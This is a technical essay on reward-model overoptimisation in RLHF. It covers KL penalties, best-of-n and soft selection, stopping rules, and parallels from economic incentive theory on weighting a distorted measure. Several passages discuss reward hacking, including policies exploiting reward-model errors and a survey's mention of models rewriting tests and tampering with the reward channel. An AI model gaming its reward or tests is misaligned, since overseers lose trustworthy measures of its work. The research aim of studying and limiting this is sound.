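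and the average error on the trained policy's outputs can't exceed the product. In the three-output example, where only C's score is wrong (by 2) and C has a reference probability of 5%, the typical error is 0.45. At w/β = 1 the factor is 1.3, and it grows to 2.4 at w/β = 2 and 4.3 at w/β = 5. By then the learned reward overstates the policy's quality by 1.93 on average, which is almost exactly the bound. The reward model's errors are the same as before, but the policy now produces C 97% of the time.

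Adversarial failure deserves more attention now than it did in 2022. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey forms of reward hacking that include rewriting tests and tampering with the channel that delivers the reward. The 2022 study includes a warning that its curves might break down for models that can do these things.

The experiment measured how far a learned reward differed from the gold reward, but not how far the gold reward differed from what people want. If the human raters behind a gold reward like flattery, more flattery raises the gold reward too, and true quality can peak well before the measured curve does. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that two reward models may share errors, which would make the learned reward look more accurate than it is, and that all the main experiments used one set of instructions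 for language models.

### The KL penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also trained the same policy with several values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. With a larger β, the policy settled closer to the reference, but at any given distance from it, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. Increasing β therefore affected quality much like ending the run sooner.

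The KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance from the reference policy. The exact solution in the first section predicts this, because π* has the highest expected learned reward of any policy at its distance. But the extra learned reward brought no extra gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. The study therefore used no KL penalty in its other reinforcement-learning runs.

If this result holds generally, lowering w/β and stopping early can reach the same point on the same curve. The penalty is more practical because the run settles at a distance by itself, so nobody has to stop it at the right moment. But the result comes from one set-up, and the researchers caution that it could depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its own recent version. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit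 penalty did, and the researchers could not say why.

The penalty can also be weaker in practice than in the formula. Developers estimate it from sampled outputs, using the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. Many clip that logarithm at some limit τ to keep rare extreme values from destabilising training. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more samples don't remove. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and τ = 5, no single output can incur a penalty above 0.25, even if it has become thousands of times more likely, so a modest error in the learned reward can outweigh the penalty.

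### Training without a penalty

Some recent reasoning models train without a KL penalty. However, developers often use verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and a successful run on such a reward is poor evidence that a policy trained on a learned reward needs no restraint. Unlike a reward model, a correct answer key remains correct however far the policy moves from the reference. Extremal failure, the most likely cause of the fall in the 2022 curves, is therefore much less of a risk with a verifiable reward.

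A verifiable reward can still leave out part of what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final answer encourages guesses and invented reasoning, because a sound derivation and a lucky shortcut receive the same score. The two simple unit tests in the previous section's programming experiment had a similar gap. A developer who drops the penalty because a check is exact may still be relying on an incomplete check.

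When a policy is trained on a learned reward without a penalty, its true quality follows the familiar rise and fall. The 2022 study used no penalty in its reinforcement learning, except in the runs that tested one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also trained without a penalty, using newer software and models. They trained a Qwen2.5 policy of 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward that agreed with the gold reward on 85.7% of pairs, and averaged each result over five runs.

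| Algorithm | Highest gain in gold reward | Gain in learned reward at that point | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |

By the time the gold reward peaked, the learned reward had risen about twice as much. GRPO moved further from its starting policy before its peak and gained only slightly more. These runs confirm that the peak also occurs outside the GPT-3 models of 2022, but the policy was tiny by current standards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* took its outputs from a model of 4 billion parameters and did no policy training. How many nats a much larger policy can safely move from its starting point is still unknown.

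### Rules for stopping

The safest rule would stop training before true quality could fall, without needing to measure it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a rule in simulated environments. The rule treats the learned and true rewards as directions and needs an upper limit on the angle between them. It stops training once further progress on the learned reward might lower some reward within that angle. This prevented true quality from falling in every case. But because the rule guards against the worst reward the angle allows, it usually stopped too soon, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. A developer would also have to know the angle, which is hard to establish for a language model.

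A second measure of quality makes a less cautious rule possible. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed one for best-of-n. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both a learned reward and a trusted score, which could come from a stronger model too slow for everyday use. It then estimates r(u), the true quality of an output at position u in the learned ranking, and solves for the n at which the slope of expected quality is zero:

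∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

A small share of bad outputs can make the best n small. In a hypothetical case, suppose an output whose score is at quantile u has true quality r(u) = u − u^99. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The expected quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99), which is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.82 at n = 10, 0.49 again at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000. A developer who drew 100 samples would therefore lose everything gained from selection, even though the score was a good guide for more than nine outputs in ten.

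Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that expected quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. It holds if quality rises with the learned score and then falls, as in the invented case. But if r(u) = u − u^10 + u^1000, expected quality rises to 0.52 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 near n = 90, and then rises above 0.9 for very large n. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better outputs at very large n. When trusted scores are available, checking a few much larger values of n guards against this with little extra effort.

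Another option is to keep n fixed and select less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × learned reward). At λ = 0 each of the n outputs is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. When n is large, its choices follow the distribution π*, with λ in place of w/β.

If a policy has the exact form of π*, a small increase in w/β changes expected true quality at a rate equal to the covariance, under that policy, between true quality and the learned reward. More weight therefore helps as long as the higher-scoring outputs of the current policy tend to be the better ones, and the best λ is where the covariance falls to zero. Khalaf and colleagues give a condition of the same form for soft best-of-n. In the three-output example, where only B has any value, the covariance is zero when A and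 C are equally likely. This happens at w/β = ½ log 14, or 1.32, where B's probability peaks. The covariance measured on the reference policy's outputs would still be positive at that point, so a reward model can pass a test before training and still mislead the policy later.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n and lets developers try different weights without retraining each time. When scores are evenly spread, the result stays within 0.007 nats of π* at the same expected learned reward. A developer could use it to look for the peak in true quality before choosing a value of w/β, at least for distances that sampling can reach.

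One controlled test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the learned reward made misleading for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, soft selection with a tuned λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25%, to score 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ recovered the peak. Where optimising a reward model lowered the gold reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the model.

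All these methods depend on the accuracy of the trusted scores. If the second judge overrates flattery as the reward model does, its curve keeps rising and the tuned n will be too large. Human raters aren't a complete safeguard either, since training can make wrong outputs more convincing to them.

Without trusted scores, a developer can still ask how much to soften selection for a reward model of a given quality. The theory and experiments of Aminian and colleagues indicate that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. Their measure of its error depends on λ:

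(1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × error²))

with the average taken over the reference policy's outputs. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean squared error. As λ grows without limit, it becomes the largest squared error on any output. In the three-output example the measure is 0.2 near λ = 0, 1.3 at λ = 1 and 4 in the limit. A reward model that is accurate on average may therefore be good enough for gentle selection, while strict selection also requires that it have no large errors on rare outputs.

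## What incentive theory says about weighting a distorted measure

To work out how strongly to optimise against a reward model, a developer needs either trusted scores or a good idea of how the model errs. Employers face a similar problem when they set pay. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to produce value, but can often pay only for something easier to measure, such as units sold or pupils' test results. Since the early 1990s, economists have worked out how strongly pay should depend on such a measure, and their simplest models give an exact answer.

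### Paying for a measure of value

George Baker set out the basic model in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). The principal wants value, V, but cannot write a contract that pays for it, so the contract pays a salary plus a piece rate, b, for each unit of a measure, P. After signing, the agent, but not the principal, learns how much a unit of effort would add to P and to V. These two effects are written P' and V'. A salesperson, for example, may know which customers will buy today with little persuasion and which would stay for years if looked after.

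Suppose that effort e costs the agent e²/2. Another unit of effort earns her bP' and costs her e, so she stops at e = bP'. V' plays no part in her decision. The surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is then

bV'P' − b²P'²/2

Pay drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal can adjust the salary to keep the agent willing, so the best piece rate is the one that maximises the average surplus:

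b* = E[V'P'] / E[P'²]

where E is the average over the situations the agent might meet. Baker remarks that this is the coefficient from a regression of V' on P' without an intercept. The surplus lost, compared with ideal effort, is half the average of (V' − bP')², so the best rate brings bP' as close to V' as a single multiplier can.

His example has two equally likely states. In state 1, a unit of effort adds 5 to the measure and 10 to value. In state 2, it adds 10 to the measure and 5 to value. E[V'P'] is 50 and E[P'²] is 62.5, so b* is 0.8. The results below use the effort cost given above.

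| Contract | Effort in state 1 | Effort in state 2 | Surplus in state 1 | Surplus in state 2 | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 5 | 10 | 37.5 | 0 | 18.75 |
| b = 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| Payment for value itself | 10 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.8 reduces effort by a fifth in both states. This helps in state 2, where the agent was working twice as hard as she should, but hurts in state 1, where she was already doing only half of what she should. The net gain in surplus is 1.25, and paying for value itself would add another 11.25. Replacing the measure, even with a crude one, would do much better than choosing the rate well. A new measure that rose by 7.5 per unit of effort in both states would carry no information about where effort is useful, yet it would produce a surplus of 28.1 at a rate of 1.

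In this example P' and V' are perfectly negatively correlated, but the best rate is still well above zero. An ordinary regression, with an intercept, would give a slope of −1. The best rate is the slope without an intercept, so it also depends on the average levels of P' and V', and effort is worth something in both states. A principal who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the measure was useless.

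The best rate can also exceed 1. Sometimes this is only because of the choice of units. If the principal counted P in units twice as large, b* would be 1.6 and nobody would behave differently. To compare rates, the principal has to rescale the measure so that P' and V' have the same average. After that, b* exceeds 1 whenever the covariance of V' and P' is larger than the variance of P'. Suppose V' is 15 in one state and 0 in the other, while P' is 10 and 5. Both average 7.5, and the best rate is 1.2. P' is higher in the state where V' is higher, but it understates how much the states differ, so the principal should pay more than one for one even though the measure is imperfect.

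### The angle between the measure and the objective

Feltham and Xie's *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994) moves the problem from several states to several tasks. A unit of effort on task i adds dᵢ to value and yᵢ to the measure. If the agent's cost is half the sum of her squared efforts, she puts b × yᵢ into each task, where b is the piece rate. The measure alone determines how she divides her effort, and the piece rate changes only the total. Baker's model is a special case because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses* (1991), effort in each state can be treated as a separate task.

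If one draws d and y as arrows with an angle θ between them, and the agent is indifferent to risk, the best piece rate is

b* = (length of d / length of y) × cos θ

The ratio of lengths adjusts for units, and the cosine adjusts for distortion. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the best rate yields a fraction cos²θ of the surplus available from paying for value itself. In the two-state example, the arrows have equal length and cos θ is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, so the fraction is 0.64, or 20 divided by 31.25.

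When the lengths are equal, a piece rate of 1 achieves a share of 2cos θ − 1, so we can calculate the gain from tuning the rate at any angle.

| Angle | Best rate | Share of surplus at b = 1 | Share at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 17° | 0.96 | 91% | 91% |
| 37° | 0.80 | 60% | 64% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0% | 25% |
| 71° | 0.33 | −34% | 11% |

Tuning the pay rate adds (1 − cos θ)² to the surplus, which is a tiny gain at small angles. Beyond 60 degrees, full-strength pay is worse than no incentive pay. A low rate helps there mainly by avoiding this loss, and it still fails to capture most of the possible surplus. At every angle below 90 degrees, replacing the measure with a perfect one would add more than tuning did.

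The cosine rule depends on the cost function. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks has any value, but work on either task lowers the cost of the other. The ideal effort is then two parts first task to one part second. A measure that counts both tasks equally makes the agent split her effort evenly. The angle between that measure and the objective implies that it can achieve half of the possible surplus, but it achieves three quarters. The share depends on the angle between the effort the measure produces and the ideal effort, which matches the angle between the measure and the objective only when the tasks are independent and equally costly.

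### Noise and gaming

So far the measure has been distorted but exact. Suppose a random error with variance σ² can also enter the measure after the agent has acted. The error raises her pay as often as it lowers it, and she cannot affect it. If she is indifferent to risk, she works exactly as before, and the best rate stays the same however large σ² is.

A risk-averse agent, however, demands extra salary for accepting uncertain pay. In the standard model that costs the principal rb²σ²/2, where r measures her aversion to risk. The best rate becomes

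b* = (d·y) / (y·y + rσ²)

where d·y is the sum of the products dᵢyᵢ. Budde separates the resulting surplus into two factors. One is cos²θ, and the other is y·y / (y·y + rσ²). Noise enters only through the second factor, and only multiplied by r. With d = (10, 5) and y = (5, 10), the best rate is 0.8 if r is zero. If rσ² is 125, it falls to 0.4 and the surplus halves. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses the same pair of properties to describe performance measures in general.

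This harmless kind of noise differs from the chance errors that stay in a reward model, which a policy can find and exploit before it is scored. Deliberate gaming is a closer parallel to that exploitation. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that wasteful manipulation can produce the same best rate as noise. Suppose the agent can inflate the measure by m at a cost of m²/(2g), where a larger g means easier gaming. The agent chooses m = bg, which wastes b²g/2. This has the same form as the cost of risk, with g in place of rσ². If gaming is possible, the best rate therefore falls even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

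### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own question was why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when a usable measure of performance exists. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the principal can measure, and higher-order thinking, which the principal cannot. She does some of the second even without being paid extra for it. The best rate for measured performance is

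b* = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes when she does more of the other.

In the numerator, B₁ is the principal's gain when higher pay attracts one more unit of effort to the measured task. The teacher then withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the unmeasured task, which loses the principal B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. The denominator corrects for risk, and it equals 1 if the teacher is indifferent to risk or the measure is free of noise.

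For a risk-neutral teacher with B₁ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 1 if the unmeasured task is worthless, 0.5 if it is as valuable as the measured task, and zero if it is twice as valuable. Beyond that point, the formula gives a negative rate, which would pay the teacher for lower scores. She could lower scores without any effort, so such a payment would be useless, and the best practical rate stays at zero. All of this holds even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because the problem comes entirely from what the test leaves out.

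The best rate also depends on the sign of C₁₂. If teaching basic skills made higher-order teaching easier (C₁₂ = −0.5) and both tasks had a value of 1, the best rate would be 1.5. A principal therefore has to know whether rewarded work displaces unrewarded work or supports it.

In a starker example, about home remodelling, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. The homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without them. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and doesn't care how she divides her time. On a fixed fee, she will divide it as the homeowner asks, but even a small bonus for punctuality leads her to put all her effort into finishing on time. This result depends on her being exactly indifferent between the two kinds of work.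 With the cost function in the teacher example, she would shift her effort gradually, and a small bonus could be worthwhile.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why almost identical jobs carry different incentives. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because she owns it. Tying a manager's pay closely to current sales could lead her to neglect that value, since it doesn't belong to her.

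### Evidence from experiments and pay records

*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) tested the angle model in a laboratory. A preliminary draft, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (2020), describes the design. Each of 88 students played the agent for 32 rounds, choosing two effort levels between 0 and 60, while a computer played the principal. The angle between measure and quality was 17.1 degrees for half of the students and 70.8 degrees for the others. In both groups the arrow for quality was 5.7 times as long as the arrow for the measure, so by the formula above the best piece rates were about 5.4 and 1.9. Each student worked one block of rounds under their own group's best rate and another block under the other group's.

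In the frictionless model, each of the two mistakes reduces the surplus by 39% of what payment for quality would yield. Weak pay on the good measure still leaves 52% of that amount, but strong pay on the bad measure leaves the two parties with a net loss equal to 28% of it.

The students mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They favoured the task the measure rewarded and worked harder when the rate was higher. Strong pay on the badly aligned measure increased effort and reduced the principal's profit. Weak pay on the well-aligned measure also reduced profit, but by less than predicted, because students did more than the contract gave them reason to do. Nuño-Ledesma suggests this may explain why weak incentives are so common.

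That extra effort may be a human habit, and one shouldn't expect it from an algorithm that maximises its reward. The experiment's setup also favoured the theory, because students chose numbers using a calculator that displayed the payoffs. The results therefore show how people respond to a distorted measure, but not how often real jobs have one.

Field evidence supports the main mechanism. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers in Chinese factories, who produced more at the expense of quality when they received a piece-rate bonus for quantity.

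The predicted effect of noise has much weaker support. If risk makes incentive pay expensive, riskier jobs should have lower piece rates. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected studies that tested this prediction.

| Group | Weaker incentives with more risk | No significant link | Stronger incentives with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 studies | 5 | 3 |
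| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | 0 | 2 | 3 |

His explanation is that uncertainty also changes how much the agent is free to decide. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its project manager there what to do and pay her a salary. The same company knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit. In the formal model, the agent knows which of two projects is better and the principal does not. If their payoffs follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the better one is worth 0.56σ more on average than one picked at random. The more uncertain the environment, the more the principal gains from letting the agent choose, and pay for results gives the agent a reason to choose well.

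Baker's 1992 formula already contains a version of this effect. As long as the measure tends to rise where value does, b* increases when V' varies more, because the agent's knowledge can then contribute more.

Prendergast's argument depends on a good measure of output. If uncertainty also makes the measure easier to distort, for instance because accounting standards in Armenia are looser, the best piece rate can fall as uncertainty rises. He expects a positive link between uncertainty and piece rates for sharecroppers and franchisees, whose output is fairly easy to measure, and a less consistent link for executives. The studies broadly fit this pattern, though he knew their results when he developed the explanation.

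The older theory can also be defended. Studies of risk may mislead if people who tolerate risk well choose risky jobs. Prendergast cites work by Ackerberg and Botticini on farming contracts that corrected for this. After the correction, wealthier farmers, who can bear more risk, were more likely to rent land outright and keep the whole harvest, as the theory predicts. Failing to find an effect of risk is also not evidence against an effect of distortion. Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics firms found no significant link between risk and the use of independent sales agents. But according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, it found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, whose pay usually depends less on sales.

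### Alternatives to a lower rate

Since the piece rate can't redirect effort, economists have looked for other tools. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. The principal can also restrict competing activities. For example, an official on a fixed salary may need many more rules about personal business in working hours than a salesperson on commission.

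A chief executive's main task is to divide resources among all of a firm's activities, so nobody can split the job in this way. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) suggests choosing a manager whose preferences compensate for the bad measure. The manager divides a budget between profit, which the firm measures well, and social impact, which it measures badly. Tying her pay strongly to profit makes her use what she knows about profitable projects, but it also shifts the budget toward profit. A manager who cares more about impact than the firm does would offset that shift.

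How well a measure works depends on the correlation between the effect of resources on the measure and their effect on real output. Call this correlation ρ₁ for impact and ρ₂ for profit, let c be the manager's cost of departing from her preferred division, and let k be the firm's cost of departing from its own. If all the effects vary equally, with mean and standard deviation 1, the manager's preferred share for impact should exceed the firm's by

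(ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

With ρ₁ = 0.3, ρ₂ = 0.9 and c = k = 1, the best manager wants to spend 15 percentage points more of the budget on impact than the firm does. The rate for profit rises from 0.35 to 0.375, and the rate for impact falls from 0.25 to 0.225. On average, this manager then splits the budget exactly as the firm wants, while an unbiased manager under her own best contract would spend 10 percentage points too little on impact.

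The gain from using a biased manager is small, though. Relative to leaving the budget at the firm's default, the unbiased manager adds a surplus of 0.195 and the biased one 0.2025, out of a possible 0.5. If the firm could measure impact as well as it measures profit, an unbiased manager would add 0.405. As in Baker's example, improving the measure increases the surplus far more than adjusting for its flaws.

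Chaigneau and colleagues also list cases in which an unbiased manager is best, including when both measures are equally good and when both are worthless. In the earlier *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) derive the same basic result and apply it to firms that announce environmental goals but pay executives almost entirely in shares. Critics see this as window dressing, while the model offers a more charitable explanation. The pay pattern would look much the same in either case, so telling them apart also requires knowing what the executives value.

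Another alternative is to hide the weights. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this idea with two tasks. The principal wants a balance of both. Only the agent knows which task she finds easier. If the contract states a rate for each task, no contract or choice of contracts can make both types of agent work on both tasks. The principal can instead commit to tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate.

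For example, suppose that a coin toss decides which of two tasks pays 3 per unit of effort and which pays 1. An agent who puts 10 units into one task earns either 30 or 10. If she puts 5 into each, she earns 20 for certain. Both choices average 20, so a risk-averse agent will balance her effort unless she finds one task much easier. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average, so she does whichever task she finds easier. Training that maximises expected reward would likewise respond only to the average of the weights, so randomising them would not by itself produce balance.

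Even when hiding the weights works, the agent wants compensation for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract always does better than hidden weights if the agent has no private knowledge of her preferences, if she is too tolerant of risk to balance her effort across tasks, or if the principal has little need for balance. Hidden weights beat every open contract in some limiting cases, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when she is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise.

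## The optimal weight for a learned reward, derived and tested

The weight w that a developer puts on a flawed learned reward closely resembles the piece rate b that Baker's employer puts on a flawed measure. Under simple assumptions, the best value of each is a regression slope. The rule for w below adapts Baker's calculation and is not a published result about language models. It assumes that true quality and the learned reward are jointly normal over the reference policy's outputs, that training reaches the exact solution π*, and that each nat of distance from the reference policy counts as a loss of β units of true quality.

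### The weight as a regression slope

Let U be true quality, R the learned reward and t the ratio w/β. Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(tR) and renormalises. If R is normal, this raises its mean by t × Var(R) and leaves its variance unchanged. True quality moves only through its link with R. Among the reference policy's outputs, one more unit of R goes with an average of Cov(U, R)/Var(R) more units of U. It follows that

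- true quality rises by t × Cov(U, R)
- the KL divergence grows to t² × Var(R) / 2

The net value of training is the gain in quality minus β times the KL divergence:

t × Cov(U, R) − β × t² × Var(R) / 2

The gain grows in proportion to t and the cost with its square, so the net value peaks at t = Cov(U, R) / (β × Var(R)). Since t is w/β, the β cancels and the best weight is

w* = Cov(U, R) / Var(R)

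This is the slope of a regression of true quality on the learned reward.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the reward model adds independent error with a variance of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The covariance is then 1, the variance of the learned reward is 1.5, and w* is 2/3.

| w | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true quality | KL divergence (nats) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
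| 2/3 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 4/3 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 0.00 |

True quality rises in every row. Independent normal error never makes it fall, however hard the developer optimises. Cutting w from 1 to 2/3 lowers quality by 0.67 units, and is worthwhile only because it reduces the distance penalty by 0.83 units. Without this penalty, the developer should make w as large as possible.

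A developer who could train on true quality would get a net value of 1.00, so the best discount recovers two thirds of the possible value. In general, the fraction recovered is the squared correlation between U and R, which plays the same role as cos²θ in the contract model. As in that model, choosing the multiplier well brings a modest gain (0.17 here), and removing the error would add about twice that, a further 0.33.

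The two slopes differ only in whether the regression includes an intercept. Baker's has none, because an agent can work more in every state at once. The regression for w has one, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't make every output more likely and only differences between outputs matter.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gain in true quality that does not assume normality. The gain equals the covariance, over the reference policy's outputs, between true quality and exp(tR) divided by its average. For normal variables this reduces to t × Cov(U, R). A developer with trusted scores for a sample of outputs could therefore forecast the effect of a weight before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the corresponding estimate for the learned reward usually settled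 within a thousand samples per prompt, but strong optimisation needed more because a few high-scoring outputs then dominate the average.

The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that training reaches π*. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the largest learned reward possible at each distance, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. PPO and GRPO therefore move farther to reach a given learned reward than the formula assumes, so a computed w* is at most a starting value for a real run.

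### Scores that need no discount, or a negative one

The gap between the columns for learned reward and true quality is a case of regression to the mean. A very high score is usually partly due to error, just as the student with the top mark on one test usually does a little worse on the next. In the example, the best of 16 outputs scores 2.16 above the average, but its true quality is only 1.44 above. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this shortfall the optimizer's curse. Even if each score is right on average, the score of the chosen output will be too high.

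The curse makes the forecast too optimistic without making the choice wrong. If every score has the same amount of independent error, the output with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, so no discount would improve best-of-n's choice. A discount matters when the developer trades the score against something else, such as distance. It can also matter when some scores are less certain than others, but then the discount has to differ between outputs.

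A developer can correct the forecast by replacing each score with the average true quality of outputs that have that score. In the example, this multiplies every deviation from the mean by 2/3. A regression of true quality on the corrected score has a slope of 1, so the corrected score should get full weight. Applying the discount again would bring the total multiplier to 4/9 and lower the net value from 0.67 to 0.59. The theory behind *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* assumes that the learned reward is already the best estimate from the data, so that reward needs no discount either.

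Some reward models instead understate differences in quality. Random label flips shrink the learned gaps between scores, and a flip rate of one quarter halves the small ones. If R is half of true quality with no other error, the slope is 2, and the developer should double the score. If R also carries independent error with a variance of 0.1, the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 0.35, and the best weight is 1.43. A noisy reward model may therefore need a lower or a higher weight, depending on whether the gaps between its scores overstate or understate the differences in quality.

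When the covariance is negative, the formula gives a negative weight, which would train the policy to score badly. That may help for a while, but a language model's lowest-scoring outputs include a lot of gibberish, so the sensible weight is zero.

To calculate the slope, a developer needs true quality for at least a sample of outputs. Under stronger assumptions, pairwise accuracy is enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues study a learned reward that equals true quality plus independent normal noise, and they derive the fraction

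variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

as an indicator of how much overoptimisation to expect. It equals w*, though they don't propose it as a weight. They relate it to accuracy numerically, but the relation also has a short exact form:

w* = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

The optimal weight would be 0.35 for a reward model that ranks 70% of random pairs correctly, 0.65 for one that ranks 80% correctly, and 0.90 for one that ranks 90% correctly. Accuracy here is measured against true quality. Accuracy against human labels is usually lower because some of the labels are wrong, so a developer who used it would set the weight too low.

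An experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues with ten reward models also shows how far the relation can mislead. Best-of-n hardly ever lowered the gold reward when the gold reward was learned from labels without flips, as the theory of independent noise predicts. When it was learned from data with 15% of labels flipped, nearly every learned reward, including some with similar accuracy, eventually led to a clear fall, which independent noise can't produce.

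### Whether distance is a real cost

In the normal example, the case for a discount depends on the penalty for distance from the original model, and researchers justify that penalty in different ways. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the KL divergence as a stand-in for how much of the original model's general ability survives training. If that is right, distance is a real loss, although a constant penalty per nat is a simplification. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives another reason, which is that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. It also lists a drawback, that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

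Under the second reason, a developer who combines a distance penalty with the slope corrects for the reward model's errors twice. The slope already accounts for those errors, and the penalty exists only because of them. The penalty also serves no purpose in the normal example, because the error does not grow with distance from the reference policy.

Lambert describes much research on RLHF as a question of how best to spend a "KL budget". If the budget is fixed at K nats, the normal model gives a gain in true quality of

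correlation × (standard deviation of quality) × √(2K)

and w does not appear. A developer who halves w has to halve β to use up the same budget, and arrives at the same policy. In that case, the only decision is how large K should be.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the learned reward's weight should be increased rather than discounted. Its model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. The developer leads by choosing a reward function, and the policy follows by maximising that reward minus the KL penalty. The developer cares only about the user's utility, not about how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

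In their example, a reference policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one. Training on these true values with β = 1 raises the share of neutral answers to 23% and average utility to 1.23. Training on exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 raises the share to 69% and utility to 1.69.

Exaggerating the rewards is a mistake if moving the policy really does as much harm as the penalty implies. Honest rewards add 0.13 to utility and move the policy by 0.07 nats, for a net gain of 0.06. Exaggerated rewards add 0.59 and move it by 1.00 nats, for a net loss of 0.41. Both calculations use the same policy and user, so the disagreement about w is only about whether moving the policy harms the developer at all.

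To limit reward hacking, Wang, Lin and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and some maximum B, so the developer in this game can't exaggerate without limit. They prove that the best reward is then B for outputs above a threshold and 0 for outputs below it, where the threshold equals the average utility that the trained policy delivers. With B = 3 in the example, the threshold is 1.69, which separates the two answers. In tests that steered a fixed model while it generated text, GPT-4 judged their method's outputs equal to or better than the baselines' in more than 66% of comparisons on average. But they assume that the learned reward is the user's true utility, so their theory can't be used to decide how far to exaggerate a score that is partly wrong.

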